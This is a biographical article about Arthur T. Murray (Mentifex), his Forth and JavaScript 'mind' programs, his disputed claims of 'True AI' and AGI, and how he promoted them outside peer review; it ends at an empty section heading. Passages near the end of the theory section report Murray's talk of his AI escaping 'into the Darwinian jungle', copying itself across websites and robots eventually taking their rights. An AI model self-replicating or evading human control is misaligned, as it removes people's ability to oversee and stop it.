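# Arthur T. Murray (Mentifex): life, work and disputed claims of an independent AI developer

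## Who Murray was and how he described himself

Arthur T. Murray (1946–2024) was an independent AI developer in Seattle. From at least 1972 he worked on what he called a theory of mind, meaning a theory of how a mind works rather than the psychological term for a person's grasp of what other people think and feel. From 1993 he wrote programs to implement the theory and, without an academic post, published them himself under the name Mentifex. He wrote the main one, Mind.Forth, in the programming language Forth and meant it to give robots a mind. In his *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots*, he called it "arguably the first True AI".

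Murray is known at least as much for the argument over that claim as for his programs. He pressed it for years on web pages, mailing lists and Usenet, a system of public discussion groups that predates the web. News of his death drew mixed comments on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users often write about AI. In *CronoDAS's Shortform*, the user CronoDAS called him a "notorious Internet crackpot" who had put himself into every AI discussion he could. Another user, who had disliked him as an "AI pest" on SL4, an older mailing list about the future of AI, now thought he sounded like "a surprisingly cool guy offline". His family described his standing in AI circles as "bold and controversial".

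### Working life

Those words come from the fullest outline of his life, *The Seattle Times*' "Arthur Theodore Murray Obituary" of February 25, 2024, which is written from the family's point of view. According to the obituary, he was born on July 13, 1946, in Dallas and died on February 21, 2024, in Edmonds, north of Seattle. He studied classics at the University of Washington and at Berkeley. He served in the Army in the United States and Germany as a sergeant and nuclear weapons electronics specialist. Afterwards he taught German and Latin at a school, worked for a news reading service, and worked at a news stand in Seattle's Wallingford neighborhood. He then retired to pursue his own interests full time.

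Murray's family said he was fluent in fourteen languages. They recalled that he subscribed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as a teenager and slipped aboard Russian freighters to talk with the crews.

The notice calls the school "The Overtake School", almost certainly a misprint for The Overlake School, a private school in Redmond, near Seattle. The school still teaches Latin, along with Spanish, French and Mandarin but not German, according to its *World Languages* page. The page does not mention Murray, so the identification is based on the near-identical name, the location and the Latin.

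The family gave no dates for any of these jobs, but on June 27, 1974, Murray wrote in his *Nolarbeit Theory Journal* that he was setting up a file box for his research much like the one he had used for "teaching languages this past year", and that he expected to be more or less free until September. This fits a school calendar, so he was probably teaching in 1973–74. If he was teaching at Overlake, his Army service had ended by then.

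The notebooks also show that Murray took up AI before he retired, although the obituary could give the impression that he started afterwards. Their first entry dates from November 1972, and for years he worked on the project in evenings and summers alongside paid work. It is unclear when it became his whole occupation. He later recalled devoting all of 1998 to a single program, which would be consistent with his no longer having a job but doesn't establish when he stopped paid work.

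### Working on AI from outside

Military money paid for much of American AI research in those decades. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) begins with the rise of ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and ends with the first commercial expert systems, programs that apply the rules of a human specialist. David Beers, an editor at Pacific News Service, reported in a magazine article, apparently from the later 1980s, that an AI company or laboratory without Defense Department funding had become very hard to find.

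In June 1974, Murray had a free summer and two to three thousand dollars, with which he hoped to start building the hardware for what he called a "language-computer". He was reading published research. In his journal entries from that summer, he cited Michael Arbib's *The Metaphorical Brain*, published two years earlier, and mentioned a book on abductive logic (reasoning from evidence to its likeliest explanation) that he had just bought at the university bookstore. He had no laboratory, no salary for the work, and no colleagues whose job was to check it for mistakes.

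Twenty years later he had a home computer, a Commodore Amiga, and chose his tools from what he could get for it. Murray (1993) explained in *Mind.rexx version MX17NOV93A* that he had originally planned to use the language Smalltalk, but his copy, a small teaching edition from a disk of freely distributed software, was too limited. He could not find a commercial version for the Amiga and asked his readers, "is there one?" He turned instead to ARexx, the Amiga's version of the REXX language. He sent the first release by post to fifty people who had attended a REXX conference the year before. A year later, in *Readme for Mindrx.lha*, Murray (1994) asked anyone who ran the program to print out a session and mail it to his post office box as a "Field Report". His e-mail address was then on a free-net, a community network that gave the public free access.

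Murray got some expert help. In the manual he recalled that a professional engineer who built robots as a hobby visited him while in Seattle on business and gave him a lesson in Forth. A former IBM engineer had helped with the REXX code. But these were favors from people with other jobs, and none of them was responsible for testing the theory.

Murray looked for other readers on Usenet, a network that started around 1980. Users posted messages to "newsgroups", each on one subject, and the computers in the network passed copies to one another, with no central owner. Some groups had a moderator who chose what appeared; in the others, anyone with access could post. Linus Torvalds announced the Linux operating system on Usenet, and Tim Berners-Lee announced the World Wide Web there. When Murray posted to an AI newsgroup in the mid-1980s, the people who answered him had accounts at places like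 MIT and the University of Rochester. Usenet let him reach those readers faster than a journal would have, and without a referee reviewing his ideas first.

Murray's terms for his work changed as the field's vocabulary did. In 1974 he was building a "language-computer". In his manual, written after January 2008, he called the program "the AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the general range of intellectual tasks that people can. The software was far more limited than that term suggests. In the same manual, he advised users to type simple three-word sentences such as "cats eat fish", to use only plural nouns, and to introduce no more than one new word at a time.

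### The independent scholar

Murray usually described himself as an "independent scholar". He opened his author note for *AI4U* (Murray, 2002), his first book on the programs, by calling himself an independent scholar in artificial intelligence, "a classicist by training", with a B.A. in Greek and Latin from the University of Washington. The family's notice confirms the classics and the university but does not mention a degree, so Murray is the only source for the B.A. He did not mention Berkeley, most likely because he took no degree there, though neither account settles this.

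The omission of his Army service is more surprising. Nuclear weapons electronics is the closest thing to technical training in Murray's biography, and he might have been expected to mention it when strangers were calling him unqualified. He does not mention it in the author note or in the manual's long history of the project. He also leaves out his work in the classroom, at the news service and at the news stand, and presents himself through his degree and his theory.

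Murray seems to have enjoyed the contrast between his classics degree and his work on AI. *Mind.forth Challenge to IBM & MISC* (Mentifex, 1995), a November 1995 message addressed to IBM, the company behind REXX, offered the company fourteen years' work by "a - oh how laughable - Latin and Greek graduate working on AI". Evidently he had heard the joke before and chose to make it first. In the same message, he wrote that he attended monthly meetings of the Northwest Computer Society in Seattle in the 1970s, and that when the society needed a volunteer for its newsletter, he held back to concentrate on AI. By his account, the volunteer was Tim Paterson (Murray spelled it "Patterson"), who went on to write the operating system that became Microsoft's MS-DOS. Paterson's part in MS-DOS is well documented, but the only evidence for the story about the meeting and the newsletter is Murray's own recollection.

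Accounts of the AI's origins differ slightly. Murray's family wrote that he based it on his knowledge of classical languages. Murray preferred to credit linguistics, and in the manual he specifically credited the linguistics of Noam Chomsky, who explains sentences by a system of rules in the speaker's mind. Unlike the family's account, Murray's ties the work to a recognized scientific theory. Both can be true, since Murray was a Latin teacher who had spent years explaining subjects, verbs and objects to schoolchildren.

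Murray's figures for how long the theory took also varied. He said fourteen years in 1995 and again in *AI Diagram Tutorial* (Murray, 1997), where he invited strangers to put his diagram of the mind on their websites. He said a dozen in a notice on the software-sharing site SourceForge (Murray, 2001) and over a dozen in the manual. He gave no starting year in any of these statements, but a dozen years from the first notebook entry ends in late 1984 and fourteen in 1986, so the figures are at least plausible. In the SourceForge notice he also estimated that readers of the Usenet AI groups had known the Mentifex project for seven years, or since about 1994, although he had been posting there about a decade before that. He was probably counting from late 1994, when by his own account he announced in a series of newsgroups that his program had had its first thought.

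Murray's tone varied more than his facts did. In the 1993 release notes he sounds almost shy, calling the theory "as yet very untested and unproven" and saying that the program shows the generation of a thought "or so we hope". In 1997 he wrote of his "(claimed) Theory of Mind" and began with "Pardon the intrusion". Yet in the 1994 notes he invited other programmers to improve the software and added that "no objection from any authority is tolerable", and by 2008 he was telling readers that AI "has been solved". Modesty and boasting often appear together, so he did not simply become more boastful with age. The publisher's description of *AI4U* lists among the book's pluses that it is the first about "the first real AI Mind", and among its minuses that better and more authoritative textbooks exist and that the Mentifex project "is considered oddball on the 'Net".

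In the manual he tells the story in the third person, with Mentifex as a slightly comic hero. Mentifex buys his Forth textbook second-hand and does not try hard enough to learn the language, and the project languishes for two years. Every newsgroup, he writes, has one resident authority, and woe to "an independent scholar like Mentifex" who dares to announce progress in AI. A few pages after comparing himself with the Wright brothers, he advises readers who want to get in early on AI to sign over their assets "to some AI huckster", then says he is joking. He plainly knew how he looked to his critics. Despite the jokes, he maintains throughout the manual that Mind.Forth is genuine AI.

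### The name Mentifex

Murray explained the name Mentifex in the *JavaScript Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) Mind.html User Manual*, a companion to the version of his program that ran in a web browser. The manual, which he last updated in September 2008, says the name is "Latin for 'mind-maker'". He modeled it on the Latin *artifex*, a craftsman, which combines the word for a skill with an ending that means "maker".

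Murray does not appear to have said when he adopted the name Mentifex. The notebooks of the 1970s call the project Nolarbeit, which ends in the German word for "work", and the entries of 1978 and 1979 still use that name. A report of his dated 1981 carries a MENTIFEX number, but the surviving file dates from 1990, and he could have added the heading when he prepared it. The first firm date comes from a Usenet post, *Artificial Intelligence*, which Murray subtitled "Lesson One of the Mentifex Tutorial". It set out nine sentences on the brain as a stimulus-response system, and one person who replied referred to "this month's (Jan. 1985)" *Scientific American*. Murray therefore most likely took the name between 1979 and January 1985, and by 1981 if the heading on the report is original.

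Murray signed the 1985 post "Arthur T. Murray" and put his own name on the 1993 and 1994 releases, so "Mentifex" was never a disguise. In those years it was the name of his work, first a tutorial and then "Project Mentifex". By the time of the manuals it had become a name for Murray himself, and the project's history is told as his. He also called himself "your humble AI Mind maintainer" in a 2018 blog post, *Natural language understanding in first working artificial intelligence*, which describes a program that had trouble telling itself apart from its creator.

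## Murray's theory, his programs and what he claimed for them

Murray wrote his first program more than twenty years after his first notebook entry. In the Mentifex manual for Mind.Forth, he wrote that developing the theory had been "far more difficult" than writing the software. He also wrote that his program could think where other ambitious projects had failed because it had a theory behind it.

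### What a mind needs

On November 25, 1972, under the heading "Threshold Parameters of Consciousness", Murray asked what a thing needs, at a minimum, to be conscious and intelligent. He took the use of language as a rough sign of such a mind. His four requirements were a world to exist in, senses, a memory, and some way of acting, which he called motor output. He considered memory the most important, and wondered whether symbols, in the form of words, should be a fifth.

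He then tried to quantify the minimum. By his count, a screen of n light receptors, each either on or off, can show 2ⁿ − 1 different images, apparently excluding the blank one. That gives one image for one receptor and 1,023 for ten. He reasoned that, since three points define a curve, a machine would need at least three receptors to become conscious of curvature, and probably more for contrast.

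To learn, the machine would compare each new frame from its senses with several or many older frames in memory. Where it found a change or a likeness, it would join the frames with an "associative tag", a link that lets one memory call up another. It would start with very little built in and take its order from the outside world. Early in 1973 Murray added a random mechanism to start it moving, like an infant waving its arms in a crib.

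By July 1973 Murray had concluded that the core of an intellect could be quite small, a modest number of switches made of any reliable material. The senses and the memory would make up most of the bulk. He said he was "assuming that the processes of intellect are rather simple". If that assumption holds, one person with a home computer might reasonably hope to build a mind.

### The verb problem

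Five years later he was trying to fit his separate designs for the senses, movement and language into one machine, and he was stuck. Murray (1990) released his notebooks from this period in *Artificial Intelligence Theory Journal, Part Three of Three*. For months he kept returning to the question of how a mind that sees an action finds the verb for it. Nouns seemed manageable because the machine could store the image of a mouse and the sound of the word, then link the two. But an action is spread over several images, and no single image represents the verb.

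On January 19, 1979, writing on a Seattle pier, Murray tried an easier case, a thing lying on a surface. A person can say "lying" after seeing only a still picture. Murray decided that the word must come from a relation between the side of the thing and the surface beneath it. He began to picture a verb as an octopus or a forked carrot, with many small categories attached to each trunk. The mind would recall the verb when at least one category was active on every trunk.

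By March he was describing this as a vote. Five things in a scene might each set off dozens of categories, but only the combination that a particular verb required would fetch that verb. Before any of this, the mind had to pick out a subject, perhaps whatever it noticed first. He guessed that there were at least half a dozen of the most abstract categories, such as plurality, and certainly fewer than a thousand. He had not decided whether the votes were all-or-nothing or added up.

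Murray placed the categories in an "abstract memory", an idea he had late on the night of November 13, 1978. It would sit alongside the memories for the senses and for movement, and would hold only what the mind had drawn from sights and sounds. Information would flow one way, from perception into the abstract memory and from there into language. He found it slightly disconcerting that, as a consequence, people could describe an event only by breaking it down into categories they already had. He also expected readers to suspect him of needing "a great superabundance of class-structures".

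### The finished theory

In July 1979, Murray put the parts together in *Natural Language through Abstract Memory*. His model is a grid, with a memory channel for each sense running down the left side and channels for movement running up the right. The memory fills from top to bottom over a lifetime, so a horizontal line across the grid shows everything the mind saw and heard at one moment. Horizontal tags join things that happened together. A child who hears "cats" while looking at cats gets a tag between the sound and the image, and from then on either can call up the other.

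In Murray's theory, the abstract channel lies between sight and hearing, and grammar operates there. A concept links all the occasions on which something has come up. Each time the mind recalls a word, it stores another copy at the newest end of memory, so frequently used ideas have more copies and become easier to recall. Murray was less confident in his account of vision. He called it a "possibly false lemma" and asked readers to judge the language model separately. He cited Helen Keller's autobiography to support his view that a mind does not need sight.

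The programs kept this layout in a much simpler form. In the code of September 3, 2008, which Murray posted as *MindForth Free AI Source Code for Robots* (2008), the memory consists of three parallel tables for concepts, English words and the letters of what the program has "heard". Each table has 1,024 rows, and a protected area at the start holds the built-in vocabulary. Each concept is represented by a number. Every time a concept occurs, the program records its part of speech, the concepts before and after it, and its current level of activation. Activating one concept partly activates the concepts linked to it, a process called spreading activation.

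Murray thought that activation moving from concept to concept could by itself produce behavior like a dog fetching a stick, but that human thought also needed grammar, for which he drew on Chomsky. Until late 2001 his program activated the subject, verb and object of a sentence at once. He then had it choose them one at a time, so that each chosen concept could influence the next. He came to regard this as one of his most important decisions.

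Murray did not implement vision in the 2008 program, apart from a variable reserved for future use. The user typed the word "eat", so the program did not have to recognize by sight that a cat was eating, which was the kind of problem that had led Murray to the abstract memory.

### An example with numbers

In this illustration, a user has typed "cats eat fish" and "birds eat bugs", and the concept CATS then becomes active. The example combines rules from two stages of Murray's code. The starting figures and the share of activation that reaches the object are invented.

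CATS raises the activation of the verb that followed it in memory. EAT in "cats eat fish" rises to 14, while EAT in "birds eat bugs" stays at 8. The program then runs a routine called Think. Mentifex published the 2002 code for this routine in both JavaScript and Forth in *The Think Mind-Module of the AI Breakthrough*. Think searches back through recent memory for the most active verb above a threshold of 10, skipping forms of "do", and selects EAT at 14. It then calls the grammar routines, which take the most active noun, CATS, as the subject and EAT as the verb.

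That leaves the object, and EAT leads to both FISH and BUGS. In March 2007 Murray added a step that doubles the activation of each stored occurrence of the verb and adds 16. If half of the result passes to the noun that followed, the figures are these:

| Stored sentence | EAT at the start | Doubled, plus 16 | Passed to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats eat fish | 14 | 44 | FISH: 22 |
| birds eat bugs | 8 | 32 | BUGS: 16 |

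FISH wins, and the program prints CATS EAT FISH. Without the extra activation from CATS, the two nouns would have tied. Murray called this "slosh-over": activation from the subject combines with activation on the verb and spills onto the right object. In effect, he had answered his 1979 question in favor of votes that add up. Users of the JavaScript version could see the links. The display in *Artificial Mind Control Panel* lists BUGS, FISH and BIRDS as possible objects of EAT, with a plus sign beside FISH.

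After the program uses a concept, it has to lower that concept's activation, or the same thought would return immediately. Murray had anticipated this in 1978, when he suggested that a memory tires after it responds, which lets a competing memory respond. The 2008 code cuts a used concept's activation to 16. Comments in the code label activations of 33 to 48 as conscious, 17 to 32 as subconscious and 1 to 16 as noise. On that scale a used concept falls into the noise range, although another comment describes it as still available in the subconscious. Murray had set the figure at 12 in March 2007 and at 20 in early January 2008 before he settled on 16 that February. He was tuning the program by hand, and small changes in the settings could affect whether a sentence made sense.

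### The programs and the dated claims

Murray began Mind.REXX in July 1993 and reported its "first thought" in late 1994. He spent 1998 porting the program to Forth, which he liked for its use in telescopes and robots. In 2001 he ported it to JavaScript so that anyone with Internet Explorer could run it by clicking a link. He then alternated between the two languages. In March 2005 he added diagnostic routines to the Forth version and found bugs that, according to the Mentifex manual, he had not suspected.

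Murray dated the arrival of "genuine artificial intelligence" to June 7, 2006, when he achieved slosh-over while "tweaking some parameters". The date seems to mark an idea more than a working program. On the *MindForth Free AI Source Code for Robots* page, he described the breakthrough as "achieved conceptually" that day and first fully implemented in JavaScript. The JavaScript version began to work reasonably well only in March 2007, and when he copied the crucial lines into Forth, they did not work at first.

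The Forth program was still making elementary mistakes that winter. In *Mind.Forth Programming Journal (MFPJ) Thurs.27.DEC.2007* (2007), Murray described typing "fish eat eggs" and getting the answer EGGS EAT EGGS. He had just added a rule that made the program abandon a sentence if its verb had an activation below 13, but EAT had an activation of 24, so the rule did not stop the sentence. He was still encouraged, and wrote that bugs would go on appearing but "we may now have a basically functioning AI".

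Twenty-six days later, on January 22, 2008, he declared it "True AI". His log records two changes that day. He tightened the activation settings "to prevent spurious thoughts", and he made the program turn to its concept of itself when it detected that it was repeating a thought. Two days earlier he had fixed a bug that made it jump between topics, and had recorded a "cognitive chain reaction", by which he presumably meant that one thought now led to the next without breaking down. These changes improved a program that strings sentences together, but they fell well short of what he announced.

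Murray also called the January version "AI-Complete". Computer scientists normally use that term for problems so hard that solving one would take human-level AI. Murray wrote "Code-Complete or AI-Complete", as if the two meant the same thing, but code-complete only means that a program has all its planned parts. Private usage like this may explain some of the difference between what he claimed and what his software did, though hardly all of it.

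Later he rebuilt the program in Perl and went through 175 versions before returning to Forth in July 2016. The Perl program had to stop until the user pressed Return, and he wanted one that could keep running while waiting for input. That August he conceded that the old Mind.Forth had lost track of what its concepts referred to and so had produced nonsense, but he did not withdraw his 2008 claim.

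Murray made his largest claim on July 9, 2018, when he announced in *Extrapolating First Working AGI MindForth* (Mentifex, 2018) that artificial general intelligence "has arrived". By then the program had gained the ability to make simple inferences and, sensibly, to check them with the user. If a user typed "anna is woman", it could infer from its stored knowledge about women that Anna might have a child, ask whether she did, and, if the user answered "no", state that ANNA DOES NOT HAVE CHILD. But this process was fragile, and three days before the announcement Murray had been trying to find out why the same exchange made the program print ANNA BE NOT WOMAN.

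### Why he believed it could think

Murray offered the running program as an "existence proof", a phrase he borrowed from Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped to popularize the term AGI. In the Mentifex manual he admitted that the thinking was "very primitive indeed", but he insisted that Mind.Forth was no chatbot, because a chatbot calls up canned responses and his program built its sentences by activating concepts. The published code supports his description of the mechanism. The program can build a sentence about cats and fish from links it formed a minute earlier, while the user watches the activation figures.

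Whether this amounts to thinking depends on the definition. Murray defined thinking as the activation of concepts in a chain of associations, and a program that follows links between words meets that definition almost automatically. He even said that a buggy version making a few false associations was still thinking, only "erroneously". By this standard EGGS EAT EGGS is also a thought, and it is hard to say what result could have counted against his claim.

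He was more careful about consciousness. When asked whether the program was aware of itself, he answered, "At this early stage, probably not." He had written no consciousness module and thought one impossible. He believed that awareness, if it emerged, would come from attention moving from one concept to the next, most likely only in a robot with senses and a body. He thought emotion would need a body too. He suggested that a robot's loudspeaker go "thump-thump" whenever it recognized its human friend, so that the robot would hear the disturbance and have something to feel.

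### The future of such minds

By 2003 Murray had tied the project to the Technological Singularity, a supposed point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict or steer what follows. His weblog, the AI Mind Project's *Singularity Source Code* (2003), took its name from the aim of starting a Singularity. He wrote there that his program was evolving towards "full civil rights on a par with human beings" and an intelligence beyond any human IQ. In another post, *Inching closer on the Singularity Clock*, he said Project Mentifex was bringing the Singularity to the public free of charge. The demonstration that followed began with typed statements such as "tom writes jokes" and "ben writes books".

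The timetable in the Mentifex manual puts human-level AI in 2010, a "cybernetic economy" in 2011, and superintelligent AI, "Joint Stewardship of Earth" and the Singularity in 2012. None of this happened by those dates. The timetable is also hard to reconcile with a later chapter of the manual, where Murray wrote that there was "still a long way to go" and that superintelligence would need massively parallel hardware and radically different software. In 2018 he described a simpler route, writing that a Forth program that knew the whole Oxford English Dictionary and all of Wikipedia from the start would be well on its way to superintelligence.

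Murray wanted intelligent robots to count as persons. He expected their makers to grant them rights at first, and the robots eventually to "simply take their rights". He advised readers without children to adopt a robot and leave it their money, or to set it up as a corporation. He saw such companies as "friendly AI" and as a remedy for ordinary corporations, which he accused of starting wars and enriching a few people at everyone else's expense. Murray joked a great deal in these chapters, but his belief in robot personhood seems sincere and matches what he wrote in 2003.

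Murray also did not mind the prospect of machines superseding people. He wrote that once AI could program itself, humans would give up programming it and "the human era will be ended". On the page about the Think routine, he called passing the torch to machine intelligence the grandest of all intellectual challenges.

Murray wrote most fully about the danger of his AI in *JavaScript for Artificial Intelligence*. He said the AI was dangerous only if it multiplied and took over the world, which the JavaScript version was not going to do. For it to become a threat, the world's best programmers would have to notice it, take it apart for bragging rights and rebuild it to survive on the web, and it would then have to start redesigning itself at a runaway pace. He called this scenario "outlandish and far-fetched" and joked about needing a psychiatrist. He thought the greater danger was the ideas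 such a program might communicate to "a moribund species".

Yet he encouraged much of what the scenario required. He invited skilled programmers to improve the code, and told people who passed it on that they were helping the AI "escape into the Darwinian jungle". In the Mentifex manual he imagined future versions travelling from site to site and perhaps copying themselves by the thousand, "setting off virtual Star Wars". He mentioned in passing that a rule might require a travelling program to delete its old copy. Users could stop the existing program at any time with the Escape key, and Murray called shutting it down "AIicide".

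## How he published and promoted the work himself

Murray gave most of his work away, starting before he had a program to show. An editor usually has other specialists review an academic theory before deciding whether to publish it. Murray used disks, newsgroups, guestbooks, a self-publishing company and his own web pages, where nobody reviewed the work before it appeared. Some of these channels allowed a different check, because a stranger could download the code and find that it would not run.

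### Technical reports on disk

Murray distributed his notebooks first. The part covering 1978 and 1979 was a diary, but he headed it "Standard Technical Report Number: MENTIFEX/AI-3" and named Mentifex Systems as the issuing body. Universities and company laboratories number their reports in much the same way. Their reports often appear without refereeing too, but colleagues have usually read them and the laboratory puts its name to them, whereas Mentifex Systems seems to have consisted of Murray and a post office box.

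Murray wrote "Not copyrighted; please distribute freely" under the heading, and collectors of free software did so. Before most homes had internet access, these collectors copied programs and texts onto disks and shared them or sold them cheaply. Murray's reports circulated in such collections for the Amiga and the Macintosh. The 1978–79 notebook, a file of 2,633 lines dated November 21, 1990, is in the science directory of a public-domain CD-ROM from 1991. In his 1995 message to IBM, *Mind.forth Challenge to IBM & MISC*, he listed two more copies of the theory, one on Amiga Library Disk 411, along with a file called Mind.anim (presumably an animation), and the other on an AI CD-ROM from a company called Network Cybernetics.

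Someone compiling a disk like this needed to know that copying a file was legal and that the file would open, but had little reason to judge a theory of the mind. The disks do show that the notebooks were in circulation by 1991, two years before Murray began programming. Murray later put the journal on the web as well and restored the old project name, Nolarbeit, to its title.

### *AI4U* and the books

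Murray published *AI4U: Mind-1.1 Programmer's Manual* in 2002 through iUniverse, a print-on-demand company. Such companies print a copy only when someone orders one. Because they don't have to pay for a print run, they can accept books that a conventional publisher would refuse, and the author largely decides what goes in them. Murray's blurb says that on-demand publishing "makes for quick updates" and warns that the book "quickly becomes obsolete as the AI hyper-evolves".

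The blurb, which booksellers such as Powell's copied onto their websites, answers a doubtful customer's objections. It tells readers who would rather build robots than study programming that this is the right book for building a smart robot. It also promises a challenge for "even the most gifted student" to high school students who ask what use the book could be. The version that shops displayed misspells Murray's subtitle as "Programer's Manual", a small slip that suggests nobody was checking the text closely for him.

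The book's first 155 pages describe the program in 34 short chapters, most of them on a single module, Murray's term for a routine. They start with the main loop, which calls the other modules in turn, and then cover security, movement, thinking, grammar, hearing and memory. The chapter on the parser, which works out whether a word is a noun or a verb, is ten pages long. Four pages at the end cover spreading activation, which Murray considered the fundamental principle of the artificial mind. Some modules keep a demonstration going. Ego restarts the program's output if its chain of thought stops, and Rejuvenate clears old memories to make room for new ones.

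A hobbyist could follow much of this, but Murray wrote in *JavaScript Artificial Intelligence (JSAI)*, the manual for the browser version, that the book had come out in November 2002 with "bug-ridden, not-yet-functional source code". The blurb had offered buyers "the first real AI Mind". A technical publisher would probably have had someone run the program before printing it.

Murray also offered the material free on the web. *Do-It-Yourself Artificial Intelligence* presents the book as numbered steps, each with its chapter and page numbers, so the web page was both a substitute for the book and an advertisement for it. The reader starts with a bare loop, then adds a module that waits for typing, then a placeholder that only reports that the program has reached the thinking stage. At that point, Murray noted, "the simple organism is not truly thinking yet". Memory, word recognition and grammar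 come later. The reader can use any programming language, and Murray named more than a dozen, from Ada to Visual Basic.

Unlike the printed book, the web version could change with the program. In August 2008 Murray added a module for choosing between "a" and "the". In the entry describing it, he wrote that the software "did not start thinking properly until it was a teenager", by which he meant 2008, six years after the manual went on sale.

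He also published *AI for Latin*, whose title brings the project back to one of the languages he had taught.

### The article in *SIGPLAN Notices*

*Mind.Forth* (Frenger, 1998), an article discussing the program, is the project's best claim to scholarly notice. It appeared in the December issue of *SIGPLAN Notices* (volume 33, pages 25–31), where Paul Frenger, a physician, wrote the column on Forth. The periodical belongs to the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists.

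In *AI Wars*, a mock *Star Wars* story he sent to a Forth mailing list in May 1999, Murray wrote that he had found Frenger's article on May 15 by looking up Mind.Forth on a search engine. This was about five months after the issue date, so Frenger had apparently not told him about it. Murray gave "the eminent Paul Frenger MD" full credit and reproduced one of the article's figures, a text diagram of the mind. The diagram is stamped "980414atm", evidently the date April 14, 1998, followed by Murray's initials, so Frenger seems to have reprinted a drawing that Murray had already made public.

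The article's significance depends on how it was accepted for the periodical. *SIGPLAN Notices, Volume 33, 1998* (1998), dblp's contents list, shows conference proceedings in four of that year's twelve issues. ACM's big conferences choose their papers through competitive review, and Burke, in *SIGPLAN FY'04 Annual Report*, described the group's major ones as "extremely selective". The other eight issues were closer to a members' newsletter, as Burke called the periodical, and mixed columns, letters and short comments with longer technical articles. Frenger appeared in seven of those eight, on subjects including a talking toaster and Forth in space. The piece on Mind.Forth ran just before a reader's letter about Java.

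No statement of the 1998 review policy for columns seems to survive. In *HOW THINGS WERE*, another columnist, Creak (2003), wanted true, mildly entertaining stories of about four pages on old programming languages. He said he might suggest changes but did not mention referees. Columns could have worked differently five years earlier, but most likely only Frenger and an editor judged his article before it was published. The article is good evidence that a Forth specialist found the project interesting, but weak evidence that anyone at the ACM had tested Murray's claims about it.

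*Forth and AI revisited* (Frenger, 2004) returned to the subject in six pages of the same periodical. A 2005 announcement on a physics mailing list, posted by Whatcott but reading like Murray's own text, publicized both articles. It described them as an article on Mind.Forth "from the Association for Computing Machinery" and an update "from the ACM". Because it left out Frenger's name, a reader could easily have thought that the society itself had examined the program.

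### Web pages and code archives

Murray had a website by 1995. In August 1997 he opened a new one with an illustrated tutorial on his theory and a multiple-choice quiz. Visitors who chose a wrong answer went back to reread the passage. The quiz tested whether visitors had understood the theory, but it had no option for saying that the theory was mistaken.

From 2001 much of the work was on SourceForge, including the manuals, the notebooks and the program's code. In *Mind proposes common AI algorithm*, a notice on the site, Murray counted 354 open-source AI projects there, wrote that many had energy but no particular theory, and "humbly" offered them his. He also wrote a page called "Standards in AI", and in his do-it-yourself guide he cited "standards in artificial intelligence" when urging programmers to use 64-bit computers. He had written these standards himself, but in engineering the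 word normally refers to rules that a committee has debated and agreed on, so a newcomer could have mistaken his advice for the consensus of the field.

For the Perl version, he proposed module names in CPAN, the archive where Perl programmers share code. He kept a dated programming journal on the web, and later a blog, in which he recorded both bugs and breakthroughs. He also put code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, and called it "prior art", a patent-law term for earlier public work that can show an invention is not new. Such sites record who posted which code and when, but users have to find out for themselves whether it works.

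In March 2000 Graeme Dunbar copied Mind.Forth from Murray's web page but could not compile it into a running program, because the page had lost spaces and line breaks. He repaired many of these and then ran into "more obscure errors", as he wrote in the mailing-list thread *Mind.Forth*. He asked for a plain-text copy, and the reply included the current source code. This was about as close as the project came to routine outside testing, and it depended on Dunbar's patience.

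### Finding an audience

Murray began publicizing Mind.REXX in 1993 in the Usenet group for REXX users, and he continued to post in groups for particular programming languages. He wanted people to rewrite his program in other languages, and he could find them in these groups. In February 1999 he posted to a newsgroup for BETA, a Scandinavian language with a fairly small following. In *The Art of Computer Mindmaking*, Murray (1999) invited readers there to build a minimal mind "using any viable language".

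The early posts brought some results. Murray recalled in the Mind.Forth manual that Pushpinder Singh of MIT had e-mailed him, amazed that anyone would attempt AI in REXX, and that he had sent Singh the entire program. Murray is the only source for this exchange. The robot-builder who taught him some Forth had also first heard of the project through Usenet, from posts of December 1994. Murray told that story in *Mindlink Brain to Robot*, a message asking more robot-makers to help him build "a stupid but first-of-its-kind intelligent automaton". He also admitted there that the Forth project had bogged down in June 1995.

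In December 1997, Murray invited people to show his diagram on their websites and also asked them to link to his own. He had already found a way to put the diagram on sites whose owners had not agreed. Many websites then had a guestbook, where visitors could leave public messages. On December 2, a short REXX program had packed each diagram into a single string of 630 characters, ready to paste into a guestbook or the comments on a magazine article. Murray wrote that later visitors would "suddenly see the complete mind-model diagram appearing on their screens".

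In August 2001, Murray distributed several hundred flyers in Seattle at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main research meetings. Reviewers would have had to accept a paper before he could present it there, but flyers let him approach the same researchers directly.

On his weblog, Murray was cheerful about promoting his work. In *Links and Lurks* he linked to a bookish blog and called the link part of "an obviously transparent scheme to propagate the meme of AI theology". A meme here is an idea that people copy from one another.

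He kept this up for a long time. In *Could Forth be getting a bit of traction?*, Wills (2015) recommended someone else's Forth website to a newsgroup. Murray replied within four hours, thanking Wills and adding links to pages about his own English and German programs. Google's archive shows 1,437 views for that discussion and 53 for the July 2018 post in which Mentifex announced working AGI. These figures leave out people who read Usenet with other software, but the announcement does not seem to have reached many readers.

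### Why he gave it away

Murray gave several reasons for working like this. One was his belief that his diagram, drawn in slashes and underscores, could convey the theory by itself. He wrote in 1997 that a clever enough person could work backwards from it and reinvent the whole linguistic theory of mind. If he was right, it made sense to spread the diagram widely, because only one such person had to see it. The plan relied on his old assumption that the workings of an intellect are fairly simple, and readers who doubted this would see no theory in the drawing.

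Murray also worried about ownership. He told IBM in 1995 that he had neither patented nor copyrighted the material on his site, and that Microsoft could not buy his model of the mind "because it's not for sale - it's for free". He recognized that any company could read his pages and patent improvements on his ideas, and he used that possibility to try to hurry IBM into taking an interest. Calling the later code "prior art" fits this concern, since a dated public copy can help defeat someone else's patent on the same idea.

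His most ambitious reason came from evolution. Murray wanted many programmers to write different versions of the AI, release them and let them compete. In the do-it-yourself guide, he told them to publish their code online and step aside, adding "may the best Mind win". In *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Programming*, he said the test of quality was "viability out on the wild Web", not agreement with an official specification.

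Murray in effect used adoption as an alternative to peer review. This works quite well for some software, since people stop using a web browser that crashes. But people also copy programs because they are free, amusing or easy to run, which does not show whether a program thinks. Murray would have learned more from this test if he had said in advance what result would count against his theory, such as fewer than a set number of working versions by a given year.

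## What critics and defenders said, and what the evidence shows

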